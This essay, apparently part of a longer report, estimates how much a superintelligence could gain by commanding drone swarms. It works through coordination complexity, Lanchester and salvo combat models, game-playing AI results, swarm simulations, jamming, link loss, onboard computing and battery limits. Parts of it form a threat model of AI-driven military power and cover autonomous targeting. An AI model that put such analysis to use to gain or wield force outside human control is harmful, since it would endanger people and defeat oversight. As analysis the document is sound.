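Fan-out is the number of machines a controller can keep busy, but it doesn't measure how well they work together. Finding the best joint plan is hard for any computer. Suppose each of 100 drones can turn left, turn right, speed up, slow down or hold its course. Together they have 5^100 possible joint actions, or about 8 × 10^69. A computer that checked a billion billion of these every second would need more than 10^44 years to check them all.

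The problem is hard because one drone's best move depends on what the others do, since they might collide or search the same street twice. If the drones didn't affect one another, the list would be just as long, but the computer could pick the best action for each drone separately and would need only 500 checks.

Planning gets harder when each machine sees only part of the scene and cannot share everything it sees. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that planning for such a team is "NEXP-complete", even with only two members. This means that the time needed by any method that solves every case grows explosively as the cases get larger.

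Suppose two drones work together, and each makes ten decisions, receiving one of two possible signals between each decision and the next. Each drone's plan must name an action for every sequence of signals it might have received before each decision, or 1,023 sequences in all. With five actions to choose from, each drone has about 10^715 possible plans, and the value of each plan depends on its partner's plan. Planning would be much easier if the drones could instantly share everything they see, but that requires radio links that the enemy may be jamming.

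Assigning weapons to targets is also hard in general. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in *Weapons Allocation Is NP-Complete* (1986) that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case both exactly and quickly. The choices depend on one another, because a second shot at a target is worth less if the first has probably hit.

A good plan is still possible despite these results. Suppose 1,000 drones must inspect 1,000 sites, one each, with the least total flying. The number of ways to pair them has 2,568 digits, but modern versions of a method Harold Kuhn published in 1955 find the best pairing in about 1,000^3, or 10^9, steps, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. For the harder weapon problem, a 1978 result by Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey guarantees that a program that repeatedly picks the assignment adding the most expected value will achieve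 at least half of the best possible total. Such a program often does much better.

Some kinds of coordination need no central plan. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock with three rules: keep your distance from your neighbours, match their direction and speed, and stay near the middle of the group. If each drone watches seven neighbours, its work stays the same whether the flock has 100 members or 10,000. Similar methods can also direct drones to particular places, which flocking alone doesn't do. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one that its developers tried at OFFSET's third field exercise. A person marks the areas that matter most and can then leave the swarm alone. Each drone keeps choosing movements that bring the time the swarm spends in each area closer to those priorities.

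### How much could a superintelligence add?

One argument for expecting only a small gain from a superintelligence is that good software already produces plans close to the best possible. If a program's plan for inspecting 100 sites involves 5 percent more flying than the best possible plan, a superintelligence can save at most that extra 5 percent. Problems that are hard in the worst case are hard for every computer, and the cases that are easy in practice are often easy for ordinary programs too. OFFSET also supports this argument, because the robots' poor navigation did more to stop the Northrop Grumman team than any shortage of clever plans.

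The case for a large gain is that a superintelligence could also help set the problem, which people do for all these programs. People decided which sites the drones should inspect and how much each was worth. If a superintelligence could work out that only 40 of the 100 sites mattered, it might save around 60 percent of the flying, which no improvement in route planning could do. It might also recognise a feint or invent a manoeuvre during the fight. Northrop Grumman's swarm used 13 tactics in the whole final exercise, and engineers had to write new ones by hand. They had cut the time this took from weeks to hours, which is still too slow if the enemy changes its behaviour every few minutes.

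Computer games provide some evidence for this view. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that their program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players in a war game where each side directs dozens of units or more. They limited how quickly it could act, so it couldn't win on speed alone. Good amateurs regularly beat the game's built-in scripted opponents, which command the same kinds of unit, so programs can differ enormously in how well they use the same forces. But unlike a commander in a real war, AlphaStar had practised over a vast number of games whose rules never changed, and its units always obeyed.

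A large gain from superintelligence seems more plausible in choosing what to do than in dividing up the work. But even a superintelligence can't tell which 40 sites matter if the sensors pick up nothing that distinguishes them. Human commanders with good swarm software can make such choices too, though more slowly and probably less well. This disadvantage matters more when the choices change often. A person has plenty of time to think if a search plan holds for an hour, but almost none if the enemy changes its approach every ten seconds.

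## How far does better control change who wins a battle?

The drone races and swarm exercises suggest that a controller can react faster and coordinate better, but this may save few drones if the outcome depends mostly on numbers. The argument's third premise, that better control produces lopsided losses, therefore depends on how skill and numbers combine in a fight. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed the standard equations for this in 1914. He intended them for air combat and also applied them to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar.

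### Nine times as good, or three

Suppose two fleets have A and B drones left at some moment. Each drone in the first fleet destroys *a* opponents a minute, and each drone in the second destroys *b*. If every drone can see an enemy and aim at it, each fleet's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The mathematician Niall MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, solves these by dividing one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

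aA² − bB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, each fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each drone multiplied by the square of the number of drones, and the stronger fleet wins. The difference between the two strengths can never change sign, so only the weaker fleet can reach zero. The number is squared because extra drones add firepower and also give the enemy more targets to destroy. If a and b are the effectiveness of each drone in fleets of 100 and 300, the fleets are evenly matched when a × 100² = b × 300², so each of the 100 must be nine times as effective.

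Now suppose both fleets fire blindly into the area where the enemy is. A shot is more likely to hit something if the area is crowded, so a fleet's losses also grow with its own size:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Here *a* and *b* measure how likely a blind shot is to hit any one opponent. Dividing one loss rate by the other gives dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant. Under this linear law, 100 drones match 300 if each of the 100 is three times as effective. The same law describes hand-to-hand fighting, where a battle is a series of duels and the larger army's spare soldiers wait their turn.

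The table applies both laws to 100 machine-flown drones that fight 100 human-piloted ones until the humans have none left.

| Effectiveness of each machine-flown drone, relative to a human-piloted one | Machine's losses, square law | Exchange ratio, square law | Exchange ratio, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 42 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 29 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 13 | 7.5 | 4 |
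| 9 | 6 | 17.5 | 9 |

The square law supports the third premise when the fleets are equal in size. A controller that is 10 percent better wins and destroys 43 percent more drones than it loses, because each early kill removes an enemy that would have kept shooting. But under the same law, a controller that is eight times better would still lose to three times as many opponents.

By Kateryna Bondar's estimated hit rates for Ukraine, a self-guided drone would be about five times as effective as a manually flown one if hit rate were all that mattered. Under the square law, that is equivalent to having about 2.2 times as many drones, which would not be enough to beat a force three times as large. The calculation only illustrates the scale of the effect, because those drones mostly attack vehicles and positions rather than each other.

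### Fighting the enemy a piece at a time

Better control can also change which opponents a force fights at one time. In MacKay's example, a force is outnumbered two to one, but each of its units is three times as effective as an enemy unit. It loses if everyone fights at once, because three is less than two squared. If it can fight the enemy in two equal halves, one after the other, it wins and keeps nearly 60 percent of its units.

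The same tactic works without any advantage in shooting. Suppose 100 drones face 300 equally effective ones but fight them in ten groups of 30, one group at a time. Each fight reduces the square of the smaller fleet's size by 30², so it ends with the square root of 100² − 10 × 30², or about 32 drones. It has destroyed 300 drones and lost 68, an exchange ratio of 4.4.

This is probably the best case for a superintelligent commander, because the gain comes from judgement about where to fight. But the gain also depends on the enemy's mistakes. Drones with the same motors cannot outrun their opponents, so the smaller fleet has to find the larger one already scattered or trick it into scattering. A human commander can prevent this by keeping the 300 together.

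The two laws also fit real battles badly. MacKay thinks this is unsurprising, since the square law describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, during which nobody collects accurate daily figures. Where good records exist, they more often describe a series of small, separate engagements. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) reviews several tests. Fricker found that neither law captured the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Hartley and Helmbold found that the square law fitted the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea poorly unless they divided the campaign into smaller battles. Lucas and Turkes tried many versions on Kursk and the Ardennes, and none of the classical laws fitted consistently.

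Researchers have also estimated the exponent from battle data. According to MacKay, Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7, compared with 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. At that exponent, 100 units would need to be only 2.2 times as effective to match 300. The best-fitting values vary so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers this kind of model of little use for predicting any particular one. A force outnumbered three to one could therefore plausibly need to be anywhere from about two to nine times as effective per unit, and the outcome depends as much on the nature of the fight as on the quality of the controller.

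### How much do wasted shots cost?

Coordination can help a swarm destroy more targets with the same number of shots. Suppose 100 drones each fire one shot that always kills, and each picks one of 100 targets at random. A given target escapes any one shot with probability 0.99 and all 100 shots with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. On average, the drones hit about 63 targets, many of them more than once. A controller that gives every drone a different target hits all 100.

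That makes the coordinated fleet 1.58 times as effective. Under the square law, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of drones by the square root of 1.58, or about 1.26, so 100 coordinated drones would fight as well as about 126 uncoordinated ones.

This example favors coordination, because random choice wastes the most shots when shots and targets are equal in number. With 20 shots at 100 targets, random choice hits about 18, and coordination adds only 10 percent. With 300 shots, random choice hits 95, and coordination adds 5 percent. Unreliable weapons also reduce the gain, because a second shot at the same target is often useful. If each shot kills half the time, 100 random shots destroy about 39 targets and 100 coordinated ones destroy 50, or 27 percent more.

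Human pilots don't choose targets at random either. They can agree in advance who covers which part of the sky, which reduces the waste, or they can all go for the nearest enemy, which may increase it. In the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, a live flying contest between American military academies, teams with up to 25 drones could send every drone after its nearest enemy or use a program that never gave two drones the same target. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, report that assigning separate targets did better, but they don't give a figure. Students could use such a program, so a superintelligence would gain little here over a human force that also had it.

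### When a small gain decides everything

Lanchester's equations describe a steady trickle of losses. Missile fights between ships happen in bursts, and the defenders can shoot down much of what comes at them. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model for this in 1995. In each salvo,

ships lost = (well-aimed missiles − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to sink a ship

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the whole fleet.

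Suppose 100 missiles attack 40 ships, the defences can stop 80, and one hit sinks a ship. Twenty missiles get through and sink 20 ships. If better timing, such as arriving from several directions within the same few seconds, makes the attack as hard to stop as 120 missiles, 40 get through and sink the whole fleet. Making the attack 20 percent more effective doubles the losses and leaves no ships to fire back.

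Bad timing hurts the attacker even more. If the same 100 missiles arrive in two waves of 50 and the defenders can reload in between, the defenders stop both waves and lose nothing.

The gain is this large only near the point where the defences fail. If the attacker had 60 missiles, a 20 percent improvement would make them as effective as 72, and none would get through either way. With 150, all the ships would sink even without the improvement. The defenders can also benefit from this threshold. If better control let them stop 100 missiles instead of 80, every ship would survive the original attack.

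The example also assumes that each missile that gets through hits a different ship. If the missiles were aimed at random, 20 would sink about 16 ships and 40 would sink about 25, so destroying every ship requires good target assignment as well as good timing. Human planners can do a fair amount of both with a clock, known flight times and ordinary software. A superintelligence might do better, for example by working out during the attack which defences had run out of interceptors. In a close fight, a small improvement would be enough to change the winner.

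### Strategy games as a laboratory

Strategy games let researchers give both sides the same kinds of unit and replay the same battle thousands of times. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the war game StarCraft II, comes close to the comparison needed to apply Lanchester's laws. In one battle, a learning program controls 5 riflemen against 6 identical riflemen controlled by the game's built-in script. In another, the program has 27 riflemen and the script has 30. Yu, Velu and colleagues reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022) that their program won each battle about nine times in ten.

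Under the square law, winning with five units against six requires each of the five to be at least 1.44 times as effective, which is (6/5)². Better control can therefore plausibly make identical units about 1.5 times as effective, at least against a mediocre script. But Ellis and colleagues found in *SMACv2* (2022) that a program could win some of the original battles knowing only how much time had passed. The battles started so similarly each time that it could memorise a sequence of moves. When Ellis and colleagues varied the units and starting positions, existing methods did much worse.

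Full games against professionals are a harder test. In December 2018, an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the StarCraft II professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. DeepMind said the program had not won through speed, since it averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with Komincz's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

Critics answered that average click rates hid AlphaStar's advantage. Professionals repeat many clicks that have no effect, while AlphaStar's clicks were precise, and its rate rose above 1,000 a minute during fights. It could also see everything in its units' view at the same time, while a human has to move a camera around the map. In one game, it won with a large army of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, against Immortals, which normally beat them. It attacked from several sides and pulled damaged Stalkers out just before they died. No human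 could have controlled that many units so precisely, and without that control, the choice of army would have been a mistake.

In January 2019, Komincz beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move the game's camera to see and had trained for only seven days. He repeatedly sent a small raiding party to its base, and each time the program turned its whole army around to deal with it. Its fast control of units didn't make up for this poor response to the raids.

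The later version that outranked nearly all human players had stricter limits. It used the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, which ruled out the bursts, although one action could combine selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target. Its rank shows that most of its strength survived without superhuman speed, but not that it played better than the best professionals. The version that won 5–0 had fewer limits.

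OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had less of a speed advantage. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives its reaction time as 167 to 267 milliseconds, close to a person's. The system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

Some of its success came from strategy. For instance, it would pay early in a game to bring dead characters straight back, which professionals usually considered wasteful. Its access to information also helped, because it read exact positions and health from the game's data instead of a screen, and the five copies that made up the team shared nearly all of this information without having to talk. The match is good evidence that machines can win through teamwork at roughly human reaction speeds, but only in a reduced version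 of the game, because it used just 17 of the more than 100 characters.

Go players take turns, so acting faster gives neither side an advantage. Programs have been far better than people at Go for years, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a specially trained opponent could beat one of the strongest, KataGo, in more than 97 percent of games. The opponent played badly by normal standards but had found a type of position that KataGo misjudged, and a strong amateur learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help during play. An army that captured a copy of its enemy's swarm software could take its time looking for such a weakness. A superintelligence might have fewer weaknesses of this kind, but it could still have some even if it beat every ordinary opponent.

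All of these games also leave out much of what makes war difficult. StarCraft units never run out of ammunition or fuel. The game hides enemy units but not the terrain, which both sides can study beforehand, and nobody can invent a new weapon during a match. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself and could lose those games without harm, but in war even the first battle has real consequences.

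### Swarm against swarm

Recent simulations of drone battles are closer to this case. Clark and colleagues set 40 attackers against 40 defenders with identical weapons and flight performance. The sides differed in their targets and in one steering rule: the attackers flew around any defender in their way, while the defenders headed straight for the middle of the attacking swarm. In the run the paper describes, the attackers spread out, slipped past the defenders and turned the fight into a chase. They destroyed all 40 defenders and the site the defenders were guarding.

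So one rule was enough to decide a fight between equal machines. But nobody gave the defenders a rule to counter it, and a competent human programmer might have thought of one after watching a single run.

The team then varied numbers, weapon ranges and rates of fire. The number of defenders needed grew in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only as roughly the 0.6 power of the ratio of the attackers' rate of fire to the defenders'. Doubling that ratio called for about 1.5 times as many defenders. The figure would be 1.4 under the square law and 2 under the linear law, so these battles were closer to the square law. A side outnumbered three to one would have to fire about six times as fast as its opponent. Clark and colleagues stress that the exponent comes from their model and may not hold for real drones.

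A second simulation in the same work suggests a much larger gain from coordination. Underwater vehicles searched an area while some were destroyed at random. If neighbours could exchange data when they met, the survivors kept what a lost vehicle had found and took over its share of the search. Without any exchange, a group needed roughly three times as many vehicles to bring back data on 20 percent of the area, and about ten times as many for 80 percent. However, this compares coordinated vehicles with ones that could not cooperate at all, and the simulation assumed that survivors learned of each loss instantly and had no opponent to outwit.

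Better targeting brought a smaller gain in a test of fixed defences. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated four guns defending three sites against 50 attacking drones. Over 500 attacks, a hand-written targeting rule let through 52.1 percent of the possible damage, and a small neural network controlling the same guns let through 40.7 percent. The network prevented about a quarter more damage than the rule.

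One reason may be that the rule ranked drones by the danger they posed and ignored how far each gun had to turn to aim at them. The network's guns were locked on to a target 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent under the rule. Palmas works for a company that develops such software. His attackers also followed fixed paths, so the gain could be smaller against an enemy that adapts.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) compared defenders that stayed still with the same defenders flying computer-planned paths. In both cases, 25 defenders guarded a site against 100 attackers and had longer-ranged, faster-firing weapons. When the defenders stayed still, some attackers broke through and destroyed the site. With planned paths, both the site and the defenders were more likely to survive. Staying still is a very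 weak baseline, though, because human pilots would at least have moved.

Small hardware differences had large effects in the same study. When Walton and colleagues gave a 10 percent advantage in weapon range to the defenders instead of the 50 attackers, the number of defenders needed fell from 52 to 37 in one version of the model and from 65 to 30 in another. A modest difference in equipment can thus matter as much as better software in these simulations, so comparisons of controllers are of little use unless the hardware is very closely matched.

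These studies measure battles by what survives or how much damage gets through, rather than by exchange ratio, so their results cannot be compared directly with the ratios from Lanchester's laws. They also compare one program with another, and none includes a human-piloted swarm.

A planner can also win a simulated battle because of a flaw in the model. In a third version of the model, defenders that had almost certainly been shot down kept repelling attackers. The planning software used them as a barrier, an effect that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding", and calculated that 21 defenders would be enough, whichever side had the longer range. In the more realistic versions, the defense required between 30 and 65. In a larger test with 200 defenders and 2,066 attackers, the third version greatly overestimated the site's chance of survival compared with simulations that removed destroyed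 drones.

A superintelligence would probably notice a mistake this obvious. But it might not discover a subtler one, such as a slightly wrong assumption about how enemy pilots behave under fire, until real combat.

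## What do radio links, onboard computers and batteries allow?

In StarCraft, every order reaches its unit at once, and computing the orders doesn't drain the units' batteries. A real drone must either receive its orders over a link or work them out on an onboard computer, which drains its battery. An AI in a data centre can use as much computing power as its owner can supply, but it needs a link to every machine it directs. A computer small enough for a drone to carry can work without that link but is far less powerful. The argument's fourth premise, that the advantage survives physical limits and countermeasures, depends on how well a force can combine the data-centre AI with onboard computers.

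### Delay over long distances

A signal travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds. Satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, are about 65 times closer than geostationary ones. This cuts the one-way delay from about 240 milliseconds to about 4 when a satellite is overhead. Network equipment adds further delay.

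An AI 2,000 kilometres from its drone would therefore need at least 20 milliseconds to receive a picture and get a command back to the drone. A drone flying at 25 m/s moves half a metre in that time. From the far side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away, the round trip through fibre would take 200 milliseconds. The racing drone Swift's 40 milliseconds from sensing to command would bring the total to 240 milliseconds, slightly slower than an expert pilot flying from beside the track. At that distance the AI would lose its advantage in reflexes but could still plan just as well.

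Ukraine's defense minister says pilots have shot down targets with interceptor drones flown from "hundreds and thousands of kilometers" away, according to Pakhnyuk (2026) in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*. The manufacturer Wild Hornets also announced a flight with the pilot 2,000 kilometres from the drone. Pakhnyuk places the pilot in northern Ukraine, but Stezhensky (2026), in *Wild Hornets sets new Sting drone mark*, places the drone there and the pilot abroad. Stezhensky's version fits the distance better, since Ukraine is only about 1,300 kilometres across. Defence Blog's *Ukraine firm tests 2,000 km drone intercept control system* adds that the system had completed several months of combat trials. All these reports rely on the minister or the manufacturer, and none gives a delay or a hit rate. Still, the physics of signal delay does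 not make control over these distances implausible.

### How much can one channel carry?

Capacity is a harder limit than delay. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power at the receiver. No code can exceed this limit, even one that a superintelligence invents. A 100 MHz channel with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 carries at most about 666 Mbit/s, or 333 video streams of 2 Mbit/s each.

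Jamming lowers the ratio. The last column of the table assumes that each drone interprets its own video and sends only its position, battery level and detections, at 1,000 bits a second.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity | Video streams | Short reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no jamming) | 666 Mbit/s | 333 | 666,000 |
| 1 | 100 Mbit/s | 50 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 14 Mbit/s | 6 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 Mbit/s | 0 | 1,400 |

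These are theoretical maximums, and real radios lose the connection before reaching them. But if drones process video onboard and send short reports instead, 2,000 times as many can share the channel. A swarm of a million drones, the low end of Amodei's "millions or billions", would need about 3,000 such channels for live video but only two for short reports.

Transmitting with ten times the power would raise the capacity of the unjammed channel by only half, to about 1,000 Mbit/s. Reusing frequencies works better, because groups of drones that are far enough apart can use the same channel without interfering with each other, as mobile phone cells do. Ten such groups could carry up to ten times as much data. Directional antennas help most against jamming. If the jamming arrives ten times as strong as the signal, an antenna that is 100 times less sensitive in the jammer's direction raises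 the capacity from 14 to about 330 Mbit/s. The antenna doesn't help if the jammer and the controller lie in the same direction.

Distance usually works against the attacker too. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer's signal from 1 kilometre away reaches the drone 100 times as strong as an equally powerful controller's signal from 10 kilometres away. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where a remote pilot needs it most. A superintelligence could choose frequencies and relay positions better than people do. It could also predict more of what a drone would report, so the drone would need to send less data.

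### When the link fails

Russia's army lost satellite links to its drones on a large scale in February 2026, without any jamming. It had been fitting the drones with Starlink terminals, which let pilots fly them further behind Ukrainian lines. SpaceX blocked these terminals on 1 February, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington think tank. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) dates the cut-off of all terminals not registered in Ukraine to 5 February. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective. Russia's substitute satellite service was often unstable and could not cover the whole front, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited by RBC-Ukraine.

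The estimate is hard to check, because weather, targets and defences also change from month to month. If it is roughly right, the attacks kept well over half their effect, presumably because many drones used other links. OSW also reported Russian advances in several places in the same period. An AI that controlled its drones through someone else's satellites could lose contact with them just as suddenly. Its data centre would be vulnerable too. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* notes that large data centres were attacked and destroyed in the conflict between the United States and Iran.

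A force can prepare for such losses by having the AI in the data centre decide where each drone goes and leaving the flying to the drone's own computer. When the link fails, each drone still has its last orders, but nobody can revise them. If 100 drones are flying to 100 different targets and the defenders shoot down 30 at random, the other 70 can still hit 70 targets. With a link, the AI could redirect the remaining drones so that those 70 targets included the ten most important. Without one, three of those ten would escape on average.

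Orders also go out of date. If a vehicle can drive at 10 m/s and the last report of its position is a minute old, it could be anywhere within 600 metres of that position. After five minutes, the radius is 3 kilometres, and a drone looking for the vehicle has 25 times as much ground to search.

A relay aircraft can pass new orders to drones when hills or jamming block the direct link. The American company Shield AI tried this in 2026 with Hivemind, its software for flying aircraft autonomously. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes several Hornet drones that took off with their mission plans loaded. A larger drone, the V-BAT, linked them to the ground station. Without a relay, a distant Hornet may fall back on its loaded plan, fly home, or carry on without being able to respond to new information.

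Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* adds that a Hornet received a new target location from the V-BAT and replanned its route without anyone redrawing it. The operator still chose the targets and decided whether to attack. Defence Blog's report is not an independent check because it relied on the company's announcement. Neither account gives the number of Hornets, the distances or the share of messages that got through, or mentions any jamming during the test. The test is evidence that the software can use a relay, but not that the relay would survive a battle. If an enemy shot down the V-BAT, every Hornet beyond the ground station's reach would immediately stop receiving updates.

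In June, Shield AI (2026) said that its next trials, in Ukraine, would focus on repeatability and reliability. By November, Hivemind had also flown the US Air Force's planned uncrewed combat aircraft in formation and in long-range air combat practice, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

Many attack drones in Ukraine avoid radio jamming by unwinding a fibre-optic tether, a thin glass fibre that carries their signals. The fibre can easily carry video, so a distant AI could keep full control until impact. But standard coated fibre weighs about 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 kilometres adds 0.7 kilograms, plus the spool. Drones that cross paths or circle a building can also tangle or snag their fibres, which rules out many swarm manoeuvres. If the fibre snaps, a drone without a capable onboard computer loses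 all control.

A drone with full onboard autonomy needs no radio link after launch. Ukrainian investigators believe Russia used one on 6 July 2026 in an attack that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that drones recovered from this and other attacks contained Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. The investigators concluded that people sent the drone to the area and that its software then picked a target, probably some propane tanks.

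Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed three people. The finding comes from one side in the war. If it is right, jamming the control link could not have stopped this drone, but its operators could not have corrected its course or called it off either.

Drones without links also cannot tell each other which targets they have chosen. At worst, they waste shots like the randomly aimed drones in the earlier example. Rules set before launch can prevent some of that waste, for example by assigning each drone a separate strip of ground.

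Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) warn in *War Elephants* of a worse outcome, in which a swarm that loses communication becomes erratic and its drones attack each other or the wrong targets. They compare this to a battle in 331 BC, when King Darius's elephants lost their drivers and attacked their own side. The analogy has no measurements behind it, but their suggestion to detect when a swarm is breaking down and disengage the affected weapons is sensible.

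Many forces use only as much autonomy as they need. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes Ukrainian strike drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that use AI guidance to home in on targets semi-autonomously, which makes them much harder to jam.

### A computer small enough to fly

A drone doesn't need much computing power to choose a target. At a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a low-cost drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as its most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the whole mission took less than 320 seconds, with all the processing on board.

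People limited the drone's freedom by setting the mission's parameters, including the kind of vehicle to attack, and a pilot stood ready to take over. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a human-drawn map. Much of the public evidence comes from Scaleout Systems, the start-up that supplied the software. Tom's Hardware does not report any jamming during the flight.

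In a separate test flight in snow at −18 °C, Scaleout ran a small vision model, YOLOv8 Nano, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board that hobbyists can buy. The company claimed that the model processed 30 images a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, which is fast enough to guide flight.

At its highest power setting, the Orin Nano can perform about 67 trillion simple operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, can perform nearly 4,000 trillion, about 60 times as many, and a data centre may hold many thousands of these chips. The Orin Nano also has only 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the largest openly available AI models. Those models have a trillion or more parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, compared with about 3 million for YOLOv8 Nano. Storing a trillion parameters would take about 500 gigabytes, even at only 4 bits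 each.

A superintelligence could still put some of its skill into a drone's small computer before take-off, because training a network takes far more computing than running it. The small network that steered Delft's winning racing drone is an example. TecnoAndroid reports that Scaleout's drones also send occasional updates to computers at command posts, which combine the updates, retrain the models and send back improved versions when a connection is available. The company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said that a model trained in a desert would work poorly in a city, and that several new versions in a day would be a lasting advantage.

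With this method, the link only has to work now and then. In a test with the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout weakened and then cut the connection to a computer in Uppsala. The computer kept analysing pictures at full speed, stored what it found and sent the most urgent data first when the connection returned. Until then, no other part of the force could use those detections. A drone that meets something new during the break must also rely on its small model, however capable the AI that trained it is.

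### How long does the battery last?

A hovering drone stays up by pushing air downwards. The least power this can take is

P = T^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

T is the thrust, which equals the drone's weight, ρ is the density of the air, and A is the total area swept by the propellers. A 1-kilogram quadcopter needs 9.81 newtons of thrust to hover. With four propellers, each 25 centimetres across, A is 0.196 m², and the ideal power at sea level is about 44 watts. Real motors and propellers waste roughly half of what the battery supplies, so the drone needs about 89 watts. If 300 grams of the drone's weight is a battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, and the drone can safely use 80 percent of that energy, it has 48 watt-hours and can hover for about 33 minutes.

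The table shows how carrying more affects the drone. The computer is an Orin Nano that draws 25 watts and weighs an assumed 100 grams with its cooling and mounting.

| Added to the 1 kg quadcopter | Total power | Hover time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 W | 33 min |
| Computer | 127 W | 23 min |
| 500 g payload | 163 W | 18 min |
| Computer and 500 g payload | 204 W | 14 min |
| Second 300 g battery | 131 W | 44 min |

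Hovering uses most of the energy in every case, but the computer alone shortens the flight by ten minutes. An H100 GPU would be impractical because it can draw 700 watts, enough to empty the original battery in about four minutes even with the drone on the ground.

A bigger battery helps less and less, because the drone has to lift it. Doubling the battery adds only a third to the hover time. The time is longest when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone, at about 50 minutes, and any larger battery shortens the flight. That also assumes that the motors and frame could carry the load without getting heavier themselves. (Much smaller machines face different limits on power and communication.)

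Better planning can get more use from the same battery. A drone that lands on a roof and switches off its motors could run its camera computer for nearly two hours. A superintelligence might find many other ways to save energy, such as waiting for a tailwind or skipping a pointless search. It could not keep the drone hovering much longer, because hovering requires at least the power given by the formula and the battery holds a fixed amount of energy.

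### What can better inference recover?

Even an AI with perfect links and unlimited computing would have to work from what its sensors record. If a camera has a 60-degree view and takes images 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.4 metres at a distance of 5 kilometres, so a vehicle 3 metres wide fills about two pixels. That may be enough to notice movement, but it is rarely enough to identify the vehicle. An ordinary camera cannot record a vehicle inside a garage.

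Bad weather limits what drones can see and how far they can fly. Fog hides targets from ordinary cameras. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing live pictures with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times. Fresh snow or smoke could make the two hard to match. A drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s covers only half its usual distance over the ground in a 10 m/s headwind, and choosing a better route can only partly avoid this loss.

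False data can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Scaleout's software can estimate distance without a depth sensor by comparing an object's known size with its size in the picture. A half-size model of a tank would look the same as a real tank twice as far away, so a single picture may not distinguish them. But the nearer model shifts faster across the picture as the drone flies sideways, so a second picture can reveal it.

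Combining many weak sensors can recover even more. Suppose a vehicle's sound raises the reading on each of 100 microphones by only 0.3 standard deviations of the background noise. One microphone could barely detect the vehicle. But if the microphones' errors are independent, averaging all 100 readings divides the noise by √100, or ten, so the vehicle raises the average by 3 standard deviations of the remaining noise. Noise alone would produce an average that high only about once in 700 tries.

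The gain shrinks quickly if the microphones share some of their errors, perhaps because the same wind blows over all of them. If the errors of any two microphones have a correlation of 0.1, the vehicle stands out by 0.9 standard deviations, a level that noise alone would reach nearly one time in five. Adding more microphones would barely help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would detect the vehicle no better than ten with independent errors.

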